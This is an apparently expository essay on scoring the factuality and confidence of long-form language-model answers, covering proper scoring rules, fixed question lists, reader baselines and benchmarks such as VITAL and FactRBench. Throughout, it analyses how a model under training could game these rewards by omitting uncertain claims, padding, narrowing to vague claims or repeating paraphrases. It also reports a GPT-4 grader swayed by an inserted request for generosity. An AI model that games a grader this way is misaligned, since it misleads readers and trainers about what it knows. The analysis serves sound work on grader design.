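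*Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler approach, in which a program keeps each claim, replaces it with one vaguer version, or deletes it. A supported original claim earns 1 point, a supported vaguer version 0.6, and a deleted claim 0, while any unsupported claim loses 1 point. The program bases its choice on estimates of how well the evidence supports each version, and the researchers tune its thresholds to maximise this score while limiting unsupported claims.

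They applied it to GPT-5.4's answers to all 2,280 LongFact prompts, which contained 11,705 claims. The share of supported claims rose from 92.3% to 98.7%, and the average score rose from 0.846 to 0.913. Deleting doubtful claims without offering vaguer versions raised the average score to 0.902. These figures imply that the program made only about 260 claims vaguer and deleted about 620. It kept almost exactly as many original claims as the deletion method did, so its slightly higher score comes from the credit for the vaguer claims.

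### How a model could game credit for detail

The table shows the expected scores for three versions of the chemist's birth date under the two scores that give fixed credits for detail. It assumes that the draft gave the year, the model is effectively certain of the century, and a claim counts as supported if it is true.

| Claim | Probability | Ellinger and Groh | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
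| Born in 1924 | 0.60 | −0.08 | 0.20 |
| Born in the 1920s | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Born in the twentieth century | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.60 |

Under both scores, stating the decade has a higher expected score than stating the year. Under Ellinger and Groh's score, stating the year would be worth the risk only if the model were at least about 84% sure of it. Under Huang and colleagues' score, stating the century is best, because every vaguer version earns the same 0.6 however vague it is. A model that wrote its own vaguer versions could earn that 0.6 with almost empty claims.

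Basing credit on the width of an interval avoids this problem, because naming a century gets half as much credit as naming a decade. But a correct century still gets 0.18 when the reader already knew when the chemist lived. A score based on that reader's baseline probability would give it zero.

Another weakness of the two editing methods is that they measure detail relative to the draft. If the draft already says "the 1920s", that counts as the original claim and earns a full point when true. Its expected score under Huang and colleagues' rule is then 0.90, compared with 0.52 when the same words replace "1924". Similarly, an unedited vague draft keeps 100% of its information under Goren and colleagues' measure. This is harmless when comparing ways to edit the same draft, which is how both groups use their measures. But using either measure to reward the model that writes the draft would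 encourage vagueness from the start. Huang and colleagues warn that vagueness could make weak systems look trustworthy, and recommend reporting both the share of supported claims and how much detail survives. But their measure of surviving detail is also relative to the draft.

Counting database entries is also an imprecise way to measure how informative a claim is. Goren and colleagues compared their information values for 500 claims with values based on web research. The two values were within 0.05 of each other for about half the claims, and their correlation was 0.75. That agreement is adequate for comparing methods across many answers, but a model in training could exploit the errors. A fact that Wikidata seldom records has few matching entries, so it looks very informative. For example, a claim about the bakery on the chemist's street would probably score higher than one about her birthplace.

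Human-style preferences can favour vagueness too. In another test, Ellinger and Groh ranked any correct answer above a wrong one, and preferred the more detailed answer when both were correct. They then compared models' answers with generic ones, such as "an author" in reply to who wrote a book. The generic answers won more often than they lost against every model, trained or untrained, because the models' more specific answers were so often wrong.

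### A safe range or an uncertain date

A reader may be better off with "born in 1924", at 60%, than with "born in the 1920s", at 95%. Suppose she is looking for the chemist in birth registers that have one volume for each year. Given the year, she has a 60% chance of finding the entry in the first volume she opens. Given only the decade, each volume has a 9.5% chance of containing it, and she would need to open seven to do as well.

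If she instead wants to know whether the chemist was born before the Second World War, the decade is more useful, because it makes the answer at least 95% likely to be yes, while the year makes it only at least 60% likely. She may suspect that if the year is wrong, it is only slightly wrong, but she can't tell that from the claim. Ellinger and Groh make a similar point about "probably March 10, 1879", which leaves it unclear whether the doubt is about the day, the month or the year.

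A vague claim is also safer when its confidence gets lost. If someone copies "1924" into a database without the 60%, the entry has a 40% chance of being wrong, compared with 5% for "the 1920s". Jiang and colleagues prefer vaguer claims partly for this reason. They argue that readers interpret words such as "likely" in different ways, and that it is unclear how later programs should treat a hedged answer. However, a reader who is given only the decade can't recover the year, though she could have worked out the decade from the year.

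The most useful report gives both the year and the decade: "probably 1924 (60%), and almost certainly the 1920s (95%)". The reader can infer that the other nine years of the decade share 35%, or about 4% each. She would open the volume for 1924 first and try the rest of the decade if that failed. An averaged Brier score discourages this answer, because adding the year to the decade lowers the expected score from −0.05 to −0.14.

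## Scoring against questions fixed in advance

Omission, padding and narrowing all depend on the model choosing what the grader scores, so the most direct fix is to remove that choice. Before anyone sees the biography, someone writes a list of questions about the chemist, such as whether she was born in 1924 and whether she won a national prize. The grader then scores the biography on every question, including those the biography doesn't address.

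This requires a rule for scoring unanswered questions. Metaculus gives a forecaster 0 points for a tournament question she skips, which works because Peer scores are relative to other forecasters. For a written answer, the grader can assume that a reader who learns nothing about a question keeps their initial probability. If that probability is 5% for the prize, a biography that omits the prize gets the same score as one that gives it 5% confidence.

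### What the model gains by answering

Suppose the model thinks a claim is true with probability p, and the reader's baseline is b. Silence counts as a report of b, so its expected Brier score is −(b − p)² − p(1 − p). The expected score for stating p is −p(1 − p). The gain from stating p instead of staying silent is therefore

(p − b)².

The penalty for uncertainty, p(1 − p), cancels out because the model now incurs it whether or not it mentions the claim. The gain is never negative, and it is zero only when the model agrees with the reader. Other proper scoring rules also never penalise an honest answer relative to silence, because silence is now one possible report on a fixed question, and no report has a higher expected score than the honest one.

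| | Claim | Model's probability | Reader's baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | She worked in chemistry | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | She was born in the 1920s | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| C | She was born in 1924 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| D | She moved to Geneva | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| E | She won a national prize | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The model gains nothing by stating the chemist's field, and repeating it doesn't help because each question counts once. It gains nothing by mentioning the bakery on her street unless the list of questions includes one about it. The claim about the prize, which had the lowest value under the earlier rewards, now ranks above the claim about Geneva. The model can also gain by denying a claim. If it were 95% sure that she never moved to Geneva, it would gain 0.06 by telling the reader so.

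If the model has room for only two claims, it should state B and C. With room for three, it should add the claim about the prize, and with room for four, it should also add the one about Geneva. Averaging the scores doesn't change this, because the number of questions is fixed.

The grader can weight questions by how much they matter to a particular reader. Multiplying a question's score by w makes the gain w(p − b)². For someone tracing the chemist's papers, a weight of 3 on the Geneva question would raise its gain to 0.48 and put it ahead of the birth year. Honest confidence is still the best report as long as the grader sets the weights before reading the answer.

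The decade still ranks above the year in the table, but the table treats them as unrelated, and a reader who learns one can partly infer the other. If the reader's probability after reading the answer is r, the gain on that question is (p − b)² − (p − r)². A reader told only that the 1920s are 95% likely would give each year of the decade 9.5%, for a total gain of 0.82 on the two questions. A reader told only that 1924 is 60% likely would put the decade at about 64%, for a total gain of 0.97. Telling the reader both gains 1.07. So if the grader scores what a reader can infer, a model with room for only one claim should give the year.

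### Scoring a reader's forecasts

Band and colleagues built a training method around such a reader. They call a model linguistically calibrated, for a given reader, if its texts enable that reader to make calibrated forecasts about related questions. Because only the effect on the reader's forecasts counts, the grader doesn't need to split the text into claims, and the model can express doubt in any form, such as a percentage, a phrase like "fairly sure" or a list of alternatives. Band and colleagues justify this approach by how readers use a text. For example, a doctor who reads a clinical note has to judge which condition the patient has before choosing a treatment, and calibrated forecasts let her estimate correctly how well her choices will turn out on average.

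Their questions come from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. A language model turns each question into a request for a paragraph on the same subject. One request, for example, concerns a classic novel whose young hero hides in an apple barrel on a ship (the answer is *Treasure Island*). Training then has three steps:

1. Llama 2 7B, a small open model, writes eight paragraphs for each of 10,000 requests. Claude 2 merges each set of eight into one paragraph, with confidences based on how many of the eight made each claim. Llama learns to imitate the merged paragraphs.
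2. Claude plays the reader for another 20,000 questions. It lists the answers that a paragraph offers and gives each one a probability, ignoring anything it already knows. Two smaller models learn to do the same, so that the next step doesn't need Claude.
3. In reinforcement learning on 40,000 more questions, Llama writes a paragraph, the small models forecast the answer, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability they give to the correct one. Other terms keep the probabilities adding up to 100% and keep Llama close to its state after the first step.

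This reward penalizes silence. With the constants the researchers used, a paragraph that states the correct answer with certainty scores 5 points, one that states a wrong answer with certainty scores about −4.2, and one that offers no answer scores about −9.2. A paragraph that spreads its confidence evenly over ten candidates, one of them correct, scores 2.7. The model therefore has a strong incentive to offer its uncertain guesses and say how uncertain they are.

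The table compares the result with the same base model trained by reinforcement learning to give correct answers without stating confidences. Each cell gives accuracy, with expected calibration error in brackets. The model didn't train on SciQ (science exam questions) or BioASQ (biomedical questions).

| Test | Trained for correctness | After step 1 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, simulated reader | 63% (0.37) | 61% (0.17) | 65% (0.11) |
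| TriviaQA, human readers | 60% (0.40) | 57% (0.16) | 60% (0.12) |
| SciQ, simulated reader | 56% (0.44) | 55% (0.31) | 57% (0.21) |
| BioASQ, simulated reader | 38% (0.62) | 39% (0.39) | 39% (0.34) |
| Biographies, claim by claim | 40% (0.60) | 44% (0.30) | 47% (0.27) |

The calibration errors in the first column are large partly because that model states no confidences. The simulated evaluation treats it as certain of everything, so its calibration error equals its error rate. The last two columns show more clearly the effect of scoring the reader's forecasts, which cut calibration error by about a third on TriviaQA and SciQ but only by about an eighth on BioASQ and the biographies. Leaving out answers can't explain the gains on the question sets, because the evaluation counted a paragraph with no answer as a wrong answer given with full confidence.

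The biography test has no fixed questions, so the model again chooses which claims to state. After step 1, the model was more accurate than the one trained for correctness on biographies (44% against 40%), but less accurate on TriviaQA (61% against 63%). Band and colleagues attribute its surprising accuracy on biographies to a higher proportion of less precise claims, an example of narrowing.

*From General to Targeted Rewards* (2025), a later method, has a language model read each text and try to answer several fixed questions from it. The reward is the share of questions it gets right. Using more questions makes it harder to neglect part of a subject. But each answer is marked only right or wrong, so the reward gives the model writing the text no direct reason to state its confidence accurately.

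### Taking the questions from a reference text

Band and colleagues need questions with short, known answers. In *Elicitation GPT*, Wu and Hartline (2024) derive the questions from reference texts instead. They study university courses where students review each other's homework, and treat the instructor's reviews as the truth. A language model reads the instructor's reviews of several submissions to the same assignment and lists the points they raise, such as whether the base case of a proof is correct. Each point's baseline is the share of submissions for which it holds. The language model then reads a student's review and notes whether the student agrees with each point, disagrees with it or doesn't mention it. A point the student doesn't mention is scored as if the student had reported its baseline.

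Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, develop this method further and describe one suitable rule for a single point. Suppose 20% of submissions lack a base case. Under this rule, a student's review scores as follows:

| The student writes that the base case is | Actually missing | Actually present |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | 1 | 0.375 |
| Present | 0 | 0.625 |
| (Nothing) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

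A student who hasn't read the homework can expect 0.5 from any of the three. If she always writes "missing", for example, she expects 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5. A student who has read it correctly scores more than 0.5 either way, and she scores most for noticing the rarer problem.

Scoring silence as the baseline also protects the grader against some mistakes by the language model. Wu and Hartline prove that a student who hasn't looked at the homework can't expect to beat silence, whatever she writes and however badly the language model misreads it. The model turns her text into some fixed set of reports, and no fixed set beats the baseline on average. Direct grading by a language model lacks this protection. Wu and Hartline also had GPT-4 compare the two reviews and give a score itself. Adding an instruction to be a little more generous raised its scores by 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from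 0 to 1, even though the prompt had warned GPT-4 about such tricks.

Honest reporting remains best for a student who has read the homework, as long as the language model has a less than 50% chance of misreading her opinion. A badly chosen list of points doesn't change this, but the grader would then collect honest opinions about the wrong things.

Some points, such as a remark that a submission is long, also take too little effort to be worth much. Wu and Hartline therefore score only the two topics with the most points. With this filter, the rank correlations between students' average scores and their overall course grades were 0.65, 0.63 and 0.59 in three courses. A plain average over all the points did about as well in two courses but reached only 0.27 in the other. The instructor's scores for the reviews correlated less well with the grades (0.55, 0.48 and 0.47). The courses had only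 12 to 24 students each, so small differences between these figures mean little.

Lu and colleagues learn how important each point is from the instructor's scores. They give each point its own proper scoring rule and fit the rules so that the total comes as close as possible to the instructor's score. The fitted rule gives nearly the same expected score whatever the student reports on a point that doesn't matter to the instructor, such as whether a submission is well structured, but the report makes a large difference on a point such as whether the algorithm's logic is correct. The fitted scores correlated at 0.72 with the instructor's, compared with 0.29 for the best unfitted version. The rules for each assignment were fitted to only about 23 reviews, so they are probably noisy.

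Wu and Hartline suggest that such rules could help in training language models, but they tested them only as a way of grading students.

### Recall, reference lists and eligibility checks

Most factuality tests use looser ways to make omission costly. The LongFact prompts come with a measure called F1@K, which combines factual precision with a form of recall. Recall is the number of true claims divided by a target K, capped at 1, and the score is

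F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose K is 5. The chemist's full biography has an expected 3.75 true claims out of 5, so precision, recall and the score are all about 0.75. "She worked in chemistry" alone scores 0.33. The score penalises very short answers, but five paraphrases of that sentence would score a perfect 1.

The choice of K is also a problem. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *VeriFact* that a single K for all prompts overestimates coverage on simple questions and underestimates it on complex ones. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) report in *Beyond Precision* that K is the median number of claims that a group of models writes. If every model in the group wrote fewer claims, K would fall too.

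A list of reference claims is closer to a list of fixed questions, because it specifies what the answer should contain. For the FactRBench benchmark, Liu and colleagues built such lists for 1,096 prompts and measured how much of each list an answer covered. In one example, a user asked why English isn't the official language of the United States. Llama 3.1 70B replied that English is widely used but that the country has no official language. The reply had 100% factual precision because every claim in it was true, but it gave no reasons and covered only 34% of the list.

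Jafari and colleagues have a language model rate each reference claim from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and its importance to the subject, then give answers more credit for covering the highly rated claims. They found that models generally cover the most important claims better than they cover the full list, which suggests that at least some omissions are sensible choices.

Neither kind of recall rewards honest uncertainty. If the reference list includes the claim that the chemist was born in 1924, a biography that states the year with 60% confidence and one that states it as fact would presumably both cover the claim. A grader who also wants accurate confidences has to score them separately.

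Eligibility checks are even simpler. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, by Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), a model has to answer a request using only a provided document. Language models first judge whether the response addresses the request, and a response that fails this check counts as inaccurate even if everything in it is true. For example, a response would fail if a user asked for the main reasons why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and the model answered only that the company "faced challenges". *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) keeps this check but uses newer judges.

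The eligibility check sets a minimum, and a response earns no credit for exceeding it. If an eligible response contains a single unsupported claim, the whole response counts as inaccurate. Each extra claim is therefore another chance to fail, as it is when OpenAI measures the share of responses containing any error. Training on this score should lead a model to say just enough to be eligible.

### Who writes the list

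Scoring against a fixed list penalises a model only for omitting what the list's author thought to include. FactRBench shows how much the author can matter. For prompts from real chatbot conversations, Liu and colleagues asked four models to answer and kept the claims that passed a fact-check. For questions from Reddit, they took the claims from popular answers by human users. The table shows the share of these reference claims that four models covered.

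| Model | Helped write the model-written lists | Model-written lists | Human-written lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 77% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 68% | 14% |
| Mistral 123B | No | 67% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | No | 64% | 16% |

Liu and colleagues warn that scores may be inflated for models that helped write the lists. But Mistral and Qwen didn't help write any, and they still covered about four times as much of the model-written lists as of the human-written ones. The prompts differ too, so authorship may not explain the whole gap. The models seem to mention much the same things, and a list drawn from their answers will miss anything they all leave out.

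Some requests have no natural list of questions to score against. Liu and colleagues removed prompts such as one asking for the top ten restaurants in Tokyo, because so many different answers would be acceptable.

### When the model can guess the questions

The model needs some indication of what the reader wants to know, but if it can predict the exact questions, it can write for those and neglect everything else. In Band and colleagues' training data, the request makes the question easy to predict. A model asked for a paragraph about the book with the apple barrel can predict that it will be graded on the title. The question-based reward doesn't directly depend on whether the rest of the paragraph is true.

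At the extreme, the model sees the whole list of claims before it answers. In one set of tasks in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, by He, Yen and colleagues (2025), the prompt supplies a list of claims, and the model has to include all of them and add nothing. These tasks measure how faithfully a model can follow a list, but they provide little evidence of what it knows or would choose to mention. Even so, no model tested followed the list perfectly in more than 30% of its answers.

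Keeping the questions secret helps. Jacovi and colleagues withhold 859 of their 1,719 prompts from the public for this reason. In training, a grader could draw a few questions at random from a large pool after the model has written its answer. Each question's expected contribution to the score is then weighted by its chance of being drawn. If a question about the prize has a 10% chance of being drawn, mentioning the prize has an expected gain of 0.02 instead of 0.20. If the pool resembles what readers ask, the model does best by covering what they are most likely to need.

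### Mistakes by the simulated reader

When a reader's forecasts determine the score, the model learns to write for that reader. Suppose the simulated reader ignores confidences and treats every stated claim as certain. The gain from stating the prize is then (0.5 − 0.05)² − (0.5 − 1)², or about −0.05, so the model again scores better by leaving it out, even though the list of questions is fixed.

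Band and colleagues compared Claude's reading with that of crowdworkers on about 1,000 questions. The confidences that Claude and the crowdworkers inferred from the final model's paragraphs had a correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.89 between pairs of crowdworkers on a small subset. The real agreement with Claude may be lower, because the researchers had dropped five of their 15 crowdworkers whose agreement with Claude had fallen sharply. Even so, the model's overall calibration error was almost the same with human readers (0.12) as with Claude (0.11).

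That result may depend on how the model expresses doubt. Band and colleagues note that many of its confidence statements, such as percentages, are fairly unambiguous. A phrase like "I believe" leaves more room for Claude and a human reader to disagree. Both were also told to ignore what they already knew, which real readers don't do.

### True claims that nobody listed

Suppose the chemist also discovered a new compound, but whoever wrote the list had never heard of it. Mentioning the discovery earns no points, and under a length limit it takes space from claims that do. The same can happen to a student who notices a mistake that the instructor missed. If the instructor's review doesn't mention a point, Lu and colleagues score the student as though the truth were drawn at random from the baseline. Under a proper scoring rule, no report then scores better on average than saying nothing, so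 the student isn't rewarded for catching the mistake.

An incomplete reference does more damage when the grader also uses it to check whether claims are true. Jafari and colleagues checked biographies of the 183 people from FActScore against a limited set of retrieved passages. GPT-4o-mini's factual precision was 13%, while the much older ChatGPT had scored 58% in the original test. GPT-4o-mini probably scored low more because the passages were missing information than because it made errors.

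False claims outside the list are also a problem, because they don't lower the model's score. The grader could check unlisted claims separately and average the results, but then the model would again have an incentive to leave out uncertain claims. It could instead add up the plain Brier scores for unlisted claims, with k = 0. Confident false claims would then lower the score sharply, but a true unlisted claim could never raise it, so the model would leave out the discovery unless it was certain of it. To reward the discovery, the grader needs a baseline probability for a claim the model chose itself.

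## Paying for information beyond what the reader already expects

A grader can reward the chemist's unlisted discovery if it can estimate how probable the reader would have thought the discovery was. The model still picks its own claims, but the reward for each is the logarithmic score for the model's stated confidence minus the logarithmic score for the reader's baseline probability. "She worked in chemistry" then earns nothing, because a reader who already knew it would have scored just as well.

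### What one claim earns

If the model states confidence q and the reader's baseline is b, the claim earns

log(q/b) if it is true, and log((1 − q)/(1 − b)) if it is false.

The baseline's score is the same whatever the model reports, so subtracting it doesn't change the best report, which is still the model's own probability p. With that report, the expected gain is

D(p‖b) = p log(p/b) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − b)).

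This is the relative entropy between p and b, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Like the gain on a fixed list, it is never negative and is zero only when the model agrees with the reader. With natural logarithms, the chemist's claims are worth:

| | Claim | Model's probability | Reader's baseline | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | She worked in chemistry | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | She was born in the 1920s | 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.99 |
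| C | She was born in 1924 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 2.09 |
| D | She moved to Geneva | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| E | She won a national prize | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.83 |

When the grader used the Brier score with a fixed list, the gain was (p − b)², and the decade gained twice as much as the year. With the logarithmic score, the year is slightly ahead. The Brier gain depends on the difference between the two probabilities, while the logarithmic gain depends mostly on their ratio, and the year's probability rises sixtyfold, from 1% to 60%. Changing the scoring rule couldn't fix the original failure, but it does affect which claims gain most under this repair.

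MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, relates the gain to betting. Suppose a bookmaker offers fair odds based on the reader's baseline, and a gambler who shares the model's probabilities bets to maximise the expected logarithm of her money. The logarithm of the factor by which her money grows equals her logarithmic score minus the bookmaker's. If she bets on the prize, the gambler ends up with ten times her money if the chemist won it and about half if the chemist didn't. The average logarithm is 0.83, which means a typical growth factor of 2.3. She can't make money by betting on the chemist's field, because the bookmaker already treats it as certain.

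The baseline also explains why the constant k encouraged padding. Forbes (2012), in *Compatible Weighted Proper Scoring Rules*, points out that the ordinary Brier and logarithmic scores implicitly compare a forecaster with someone who gives every outcome the same probability. Setting k = 0.25 therefore rewards the model for beating a reader who gives every yes-or-no claim a 50% probability, which is why "She worked in chemistry" earned the full 0.25. Subtracting the score of the reader's actual baseline from the model's score removes this reward. Any constant the trainer adds to the scoring rule also cancels, because it appears in both scores.

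### Omission, padding and narrowing under this score

If the grader adds up the gains, an honest model never expects to lower its score by including a claim. The claim about the prize, for example, adds 0.83. If the grader averaged the gains instead, the model would again have a reason to omit claims, because its best answer would be the birth year alone.

Even with a sum, the model has to be reasonably well calibrated. If it states q when the true probability is p, its expected gain is D(p‖b) − D(p‖q), which is negative when q is further from p than the baseline b is. If the model gives Geneva 99% but such claims are true only 70% of the time, its expected gain is −0.44, so it does better by leaving Geneva out. Training might therefore teach an overconfident model to omit the claim before it learns to lower its confidence.

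*Scoring Rules*, a page on the Alignment Forum, notes that scoring forecasters against the community average encourages them to answer only the questions they think they know more about than the community does. This is a problem for a platform that needs forecasts on every question, but it is close to what a reader wants from a biography, which is claims that go beyond what they already expect.

Trivial claims earn nothing as long as the baseline is right. Repeated claims also earn nothing if the grader updates the baseline after the first mention. If it doesn't, every paraphrase of the birth year earns another 2.09. Irrelevant claims can still earn high scores.

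The score favors the more specific claim only when the model is confident enough in the detail, so it needs no separate bonus for precision. If the model can state only one version of the birth date, it should give the year, which is worth 2.09 against 1.99 for the decade. If its probability for 1924 fell to 0.30 while its probability for the decade stayed at 0.95, the year would be worth only 0.78, and the model should give the decade instead. The two claims are worth the same when the probability for the year is about 0.58.

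### Paying twice for one fact

If the biography gives both the decade and the year and the grader scores them separately, they earn 1.99 + 2.09 = 4.09 before rounding. This is too much, because most of what the year tells the reader is also in the decade. Together, the two claims divide the possibilities into three: 1924, another year in the 1920s, and a year outside the 1920s. The information they carry together is

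0.60 log(0.60/0.01) + 0.35 log(0.35/0.09) + 0.05 log(0.05/0.90) = 2.79.

The grader can get the same result by scoring one claim at a time. It scores the decade first, for a gain of 1.994. It then scores the year only if the decade is correct, using the probability of 1924 given the 1920s, which is 63% for the model and 10% for the reader. This adds 0.793 on average, for a total of 2.787. Scoring the year first and then the decade gives the same total.

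Joint scoring also changes which claims the model should choose. If the model can state only two claims, the decade and the year score highest when claims are scored separately. When they are scored jointly, the best pair is the year and the prize, with a score of 2.92, because the decade adds only 0.69 once the reader knows the year.

Prediction markets that use a logarithmic scoring rule avoid double payment in the same way. According to *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010), a trader who changes the market's probability for the eventual outcome from p to p′ earns a multiple of log(p′/p), so each trader in effect pays the previous trader's score. Splitting an update into smaller steps therefore earns nothing extra. Suppose the market's probability that the chemist won the prize starts at 5%, and one trader raises it to 20% and another to 50%. If the chemist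 did win, the two traders earn log 4 and log 2.5, each times the same multiple. These add up to log 10 times that multiple, which is what one trader would have earned for raising the probability from 5% to 50%.

This only works if the grader detects that the claims are related. Separate scores for "she won a national prize", "she received an award" and "her work gained recognition" would reward much of the same information three times. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) describes a market that keeps one probability distribution over all combinations of outcomes, so prices for related events stay consistent. That is a lot to track for a long answer, since 20 yes-or-no claims have over a million combinations. The grader can score unrelated claims separately, though. MacKay points out that the logarithmic score gives the same total for independent events whether one scores them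 separately or together. Metaculus uses a simpler correction in its tournaments, typically changing the weight of questions that are highly correlated with others.

A grader that updates the baseline after each claim can also accidentally reward a model for understating its confidence. Suppose it scores the decade, assumes that the reader accepts the model's 95%, and raises the reader's probability for 1924 from 1% to 9.5%. If it then scores the year as an ordinary yes-or-no claim, the model does best by reporting about 89% for the decade, because a lower report keeps the baseline for the year low. Scoring the year only when the decade is correct avoids this, because the reader's probability for 1924 given the 1920s is 10% regardless of the model's stated confidence in the decade.

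### When the baseline is wrong

A wrong baseline doesn't otherwise affect honest confidence, but it affects which claims are worth stating. Suppose the grader estimates the baseline with a reference model without showing it the user's question, and that model gives the chemist's field a probability of 50%. Stating her field then earns log 2, or about 0.69, twice as much as the claim about Geneva.

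Metaculus has used one baseline that was too weak and another that was too strong. Its Baseline score compares a forecaster with a flat forecast, which is 50% for a yes-or-no question. Metaculus calls the flat forecast "pretty easy to beat", and in late 2023 the average score on yes-or-no questions was +13. Its older Relative score compared forecasters with the community's median forecast, which is much harder to beat. Most forecasters had negative scores, which many found demoralising, and this discouraged them from entering tournaments.

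The reference model used to score a written answer should predict facts about as well as the intended reader would. A model that predicts them much better is as misleading as one that predicts them much worse. If it already assigns a probability near 1 to the chemist being born in 1924, stating the year adds almost nothing to the score, even though the reader doesn't know it. Answers for a schoolchild and a historian of chemistry may therefore need different reference models.

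Small errors matter most when the baseline is close to zero. If the reader's true probability for a claim is 0.1% and the reference model says 0.001%, the payment for a true claim stated with certainty rises from 6.9 to 11.5. A minimum baseline would limit this increase. Metaculus similarly restricts forecasts on yes-or-no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

### Surprising facts that nobody needs

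Even with a perfect baseline, the score measures only how far a claim shifts the reader's beliefs, so it can reward details the reader doesn't care about. Suppose the reader gives a 5% chance to a bakery on the chemist's street and the model is 95% sure there was one. The claim scores 2.65, more than her birth year. Arbitrary numbers score even higher. If the model knows that her thesis had 143 pages, and the reader would have spread their probability evenly over a thousand possible lengths, this detail scores 6.9. All five claims in the biography together score only 3.96, with the decade and the year scored jointly.

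*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found a similar problem in a reward that counts supported claims and gives little weight to relevance. For every method that produced long answers, about two fifths of those answers contained true claims that didn't address the prompt, and the reward rose with the number of such claims. Rewarding surprise would probably make this worse, since readers often couldn't have guessed the off-topic facts. The surprise weights in Core, a filter that Jiang and colleagues designed to counter padding, have the same problem unless the grader turns on the relevance test.

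### Levi's trade-off between truth and content

The philosopher Isaac Levi judged relevance relative to a question. In his book *Gambling with Truth* (1967), as Seidenfeld explains in *A retrospective on Isaac Levi*, an inquirer first lists the most specific answers that matter to her. Exactly one is true, and she can accept one or leave several open. Distinctions finer than those on the list add no relevant information. If she lists possible birth years, for example, a detail about a bakery that doesn't help her choose between them is irrelevant.

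Levi then treats accepting an answer as a gamble. The inquirer wants to avoid error, but she also wants content, meaning that her answer rules out many possibilities. If there are k possible answers and she leaves m of them open, the content is 1 − m/k. The utility of accepting A is a weighted average of truth, with weight α, and content, with weight 1 − α. If Q is her probability, the expected utility is

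αQ(A) + (1 − α)(1 − m/k).

Leaving one more answer h open raises the first term by αQ(h) and lowers the second by (1 − α)/k. She should therefore rule h out when

Q(h) < β/k, where β = (1 − α)/α.

Levi calls β the index of boldness. He requires any true answer to be better than any false one, however much content the false one has. Setting α to at least one half ensures this and keeps β between 0 and 1. If including h makes no difference to expected utility, the inquirer leaves h open.

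Suppose the list has 100 possible birth years for the chemist. The model gives 60% to 1924, about 3.9% to each of the other nine years in the 1920s, and about 0.06% to each of the remaining 90. The cutoff for rejecting a year is at most 1%, so even the boldest inquirer keeps all ten years of the 1920s open and accepts only the decade. With the decade still at 95%, 1924 alone would be acceptable only if its probability were above 86%. Under the logarithmic gain, 58% was enough to make the year the better single claim. Levi's content rises only from 0.90 to 0.99 when the answer narrows from the decade to the year, while the logarithmic gain for a claim that is certain to be true doubles.

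The wording of the question affects which claims the inquirer accepts. If the question is only whether the chemist was born in 1924, it has two possible answers, and the cutoff can be as high as 50%. The boldest inquirer then rules out "no", because its 40% probability is below the cutoff, and accepts that the chemist was born in 1924.

Seidenfeld emphasises that high probability is neither necessary nor sufficient for acceptance. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets, for example, the claim that ticket 7 will lose is 99% likely, but the inquirer doesn't accept it because no ticket's chance of winning is below the cutoff. If instead one ticket's chance is slightly above 1% and every other ticket's is slightly below, the boldest inquirer might accept that the likeliest ticket will win.

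Levi's rule is less suitable for a model that can state its confidence, because accepting an answer under it means treating that answer as certain, at least until there is a good reason to reconsider. The model would write "the 1920s" and leave out both its best guess and its doubts. The logarithmic gain lets it state 1924 with 60% confidence and rewards it for getting the 60% right.

### Weighting claims by importance

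When a request has no short list of possible answers, a grader can instead judge how much each claim matters to the user. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this called VITAL. A language model labels each claim in an answer vital, okay or less important to the user's query, whether or not the claim is true. VITAL precision is the share of vital claims that the sources support. VITAL recall measures how many of the vital points on a separate list, drawn from source documents, appear in the answer.

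To test these measures, Wanner and colleagues had GPT-4o write a one-paragraph answer to each of 6,733 queries. They then had a language model make two altered versions of each answer, one that omits the most important piece of information and one that makes it false. In one example, a user asks which tribe Geronimo belonged to. The first altered answer omits the sentence identifying him as Apache, and the second replaces "Apache" with "Sioux" but leaves the rest unchanged.

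The table shows average results for queries with a single correct answer.

| Measure | Original | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 83% | 83% | 77% |
| VITAL precision | 73% | 72% | 49% |
| Recall of all listed points | 28% | 19% | 23% |
| VITAL recall | 52% | 27% | 37% |

When a key fact is wrong, FActScore barely changes, because the answers contain about 22 claims on average and only four or five of them are vital. VITAL precision falls by 24 points in the same case. Neither precision measure shows when a key fact is missing. Only recall does, and it requires a list, made in advance, of the facts an answer should contain.

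For open-ended requests such as biographies, VITAL's advantage over FActScore almost disappears. A wrong key fact lowered VITAL precision by 7 points and FActScore by 5. The grader labelled about 11 claims per answer as vital, and Wanner and colleagues note that it isn't clear whether a person's birthplace matters more than their occupation. The test may also make VITAL look better than it is, since language models chose which fact to alter and judged which claims were vital.

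VITAL counts only the vital claims, but a grader could multiply each claim's logarithmic gain by an importance weight. With a weight of 0.05, the bakery claim would score 0.13, less than the Geneva claim at full weight. Wanner and colleagues leave open where the weights should come from. They tried weights that fall steadily with a claim's rank, but consider this unrealistic in most cases because it assumes that every claim is strictly more important than the next.

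### Which weights keep confidence honest

As with a fixed list, weighting a claim by its importance doesn't change which confidence is best to report, as long as the weight depends only on the claim's content. The grader should remove the confidences before judging importance, because it might otherwise rate "she won a national prize" as more important than "she may have won a national prize".

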